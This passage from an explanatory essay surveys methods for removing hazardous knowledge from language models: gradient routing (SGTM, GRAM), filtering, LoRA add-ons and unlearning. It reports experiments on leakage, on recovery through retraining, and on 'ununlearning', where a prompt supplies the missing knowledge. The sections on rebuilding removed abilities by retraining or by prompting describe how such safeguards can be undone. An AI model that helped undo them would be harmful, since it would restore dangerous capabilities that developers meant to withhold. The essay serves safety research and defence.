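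To test how the method handles labelling errors, the team trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. They left part of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the shared weights. With 20% unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which is a leakage of 0.7%. With filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

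Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These percentages make the method look slightly better than it is, because they are based on token counts, and a model learns more from the first million tokens of a language than from the hundredth million. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of text, such as hazardous details inside an otherwise ordinary article.

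Shilov and colleagues' second experiment is closer to that situation. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, labelling the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The classifier gave each article one topic, so the biology in an article filed under medicine went unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but the model learned general knowledge about 5% or 6% more slowly than an ordinary one.

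The team also measured how much retraining each model needed before it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as much retraining as RMU to recover the removed biology knowledge, but I think the absolute amount is more informative. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The SGTM model had to be retrained on roughly two-thirds of that amount, which is close to learning the subject again, whereas the RMU model needed less than a tenth. By comparison, the pruned DistilBERT regained nearly all its skill within two passes through its data.

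A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly. The team checked this by retraining partly trained filtered models whose general loss matched SGTM's, and the later part of SGTM's recovery looked like the weak filter's. SGTM therefore seems to resist retraining about as well as filtering does. The experiment doesn't show whether SGTM would prevent a model from performing a dangerous task, because the models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP.

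### Switching subjects on and off

A further method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), gives each restricted subject its own removable part. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several small groups of neurons to the MLP block in every layer. The output of the block is

h_out = E₁(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h)

where E₁ is the large shared part, which is always on, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 or 0. Their main experiment had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run. With filtering, each version would need a run of its own.

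The virology module always learns from virology text, while the shared weights learn from it with a probability that the developer chooses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the shared weights as frozen on such text, but in the main experiment they learned from about half of the batches. This probability controls how well the subject is isolated. In a trial on children's stories, raising it from zero to one improved the model both on the topics it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lose. Training on general text sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works in any configuration.

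The team reports results as a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to match this model's loss) / (the ordinary model's full training)

A ratio of 1 means a model does as well as an ordinary one trained on everything, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. These figures come from small models trained on stories with 48 labelled topics, four of which were removable. The last column gives the result for removed topics after some retraining on them. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

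| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores are close to filtering's in every column, while retraining reverses nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they weren't trained on, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from other stories. So even perfect removal would leave the ratio well above zero.

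Unlike the other methods, LoRA starts with a model that hasn't been trained on the restricted subjects and adds that knowledge later. The team trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small set of add-on matrices for each subject. In the main experiment, with 800 million parameters and about 40 million tokens per subject, LoRA matched the results of filtering about as well as GRAM did. If a developer can label the restricted text reliably, adding the knowledge afterwards may be simpler than building in a removable part.

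GRAM did better in two other tests. When the team switched on all four subjects at once, GRAM performed as well on virology as before, while LoRA got worse at everything. When they hid half the labels, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, with a small loss on general text (0.96 against 0.99). The team attributes this to absorption but hasn't tested the explanation directly. They also had to shrink the modules to get the result, and again the labels were missing at random.

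Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, and retraining recovered less. The second trend is partly due to the test's design, because retraining always used about half a million tokens per subject. That is over a fifth of the smallest model's training text on that subject, but about 0.2% of the largest model's. In their summary, Roland and colleagues add that the first trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, bigger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

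All of these scores measure next-token prediction, so we can't tell from them whether a model with its virology module deleted could help somebody with a real virology task. The team also hasn't tested the effect of then training such a model to follow instructions, which might strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production version of Claude and isn't sure it ever will.

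A module that is switched off still holds the knowledge. This is acceptable on a company's own servers, where trusted users may need it, but the developer would have to delete the module before releasing the weights. Anyone could then try to train the knowledge back in.

### Rebuilding what was removed

Suppose a studio owns a cartoon character called Pim, a blue duck with a yellow raincoat, one red boot and a brass lantern. A perfect filter removed every picture of Pim from an image generator's training data but left plenty of pictures of ducks, raincoats, boots and lanterns. A user who types this description of Pim may well get a picture that the studio's lawyers would recognise. No ablation could have prevented this, because no unit in the model stored Pim.

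In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of language models will need content filters even if unlearning is exact, meaning that it leaves a model as if it had never trained on the data. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, so that people could withdraw their data from a model, and exact unlearning serves that purpose. More recently, people have proposed unlearning as a way to stop models from producing forbidden content. But language models can also learn from the prompt. If a user supplies the missing knowledge there, the model can behave as though it had never forgotten it, an effect the paper calls *ununlearning*.

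The argument shows that removal can't guarantee suppression on all inputs. This matters more when the user has to supply less. A user gains nothing by pasting in a complete answer for the model to repeat, but gains a lot if the model's general ability lets it turn a few textbook definitions into a working procedure.

*Deep Ignorance* tested a relatively easy case, using 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which shows that they could use hazardous information they had never learned. But because the abstracts contained the answers, the test provides little evidence about whether a model could infer something the abstract left out. The team also points out that a person with a search tool could usually find the same text without the model's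 help.

In the same test, filtering worked best when combined with *circuit breaking*, a suppression-only method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of hazardous text. Filtered models with this extra training mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract. Retraining the models and also supplying the abstract still defeated every defence the team tried.

*Deep Ignorance* cites Cooper and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) for the conceptual and practical problems with unlearning. One such problem, which Pim illustrates, is that deleting data and controlling outputs are different aims. If the studio wants its drawings out of the training data, the filter has succeeded, even if the model can still draw Pim. But the filter only makes pictures that look like Pim harder to get, so it isn't enough if the studio wants no more of them. A law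 or contract that requires "unlearning" could mean either aim.

One reply is that rebuilding takes skill, because the user has to know what Pim looks like and the model has to get the details right. If a design has ten details and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, only 35% of its pictures will be right in every detail. This hardly matters for a cartoon, since ten attempts would produce at least one correct picture about 99% of the time, and a fan would recognise it. A ten-step technical procedure is different. At the same accuracy, six or seven of every ten versions would contain a mistake, and a novice couldn't tell which ones by looking. The novice would have to test each version, or already have the expertise they wanted from the model.

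The other reply is that developers can monitor for such reconstruction. Under a LessWrong version of Roland and colleagues' summary, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could infer missing knowledge. According to the answer given there, a model that has to rebuild virology from the prompt needs far more computation than one that already has the knowledge, and may have to read millions of tokens first. The answer added that the developer of a closed model can watch for this and step in. An output filter that compares finished pictures with Pim also helps, because it works whether the model had stored him or assembled him from parts. Shilov and colleagues likewise expect SGTM to be vulnerable to text supplied in the prompt, and present the method as one of several layers of defence.

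Neither kind of monitoring protects a model whose weights are public. Protection then depends on how much of the removed knowledge the model can infer from what remains. Filtering broadly enough to prevent every inference has the drawback mentioned earlier, and Cloud and colleagues warn that it could make a model useless for biology in general. They hope routing can strike a better balance, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. The balance may also shift as models improve, because a more capable model should need less information to infer what was removed. The larger GRAM models' advantage on removed subjects probably comes partly from a better grasp of language in general, but some of it may come from such inference.
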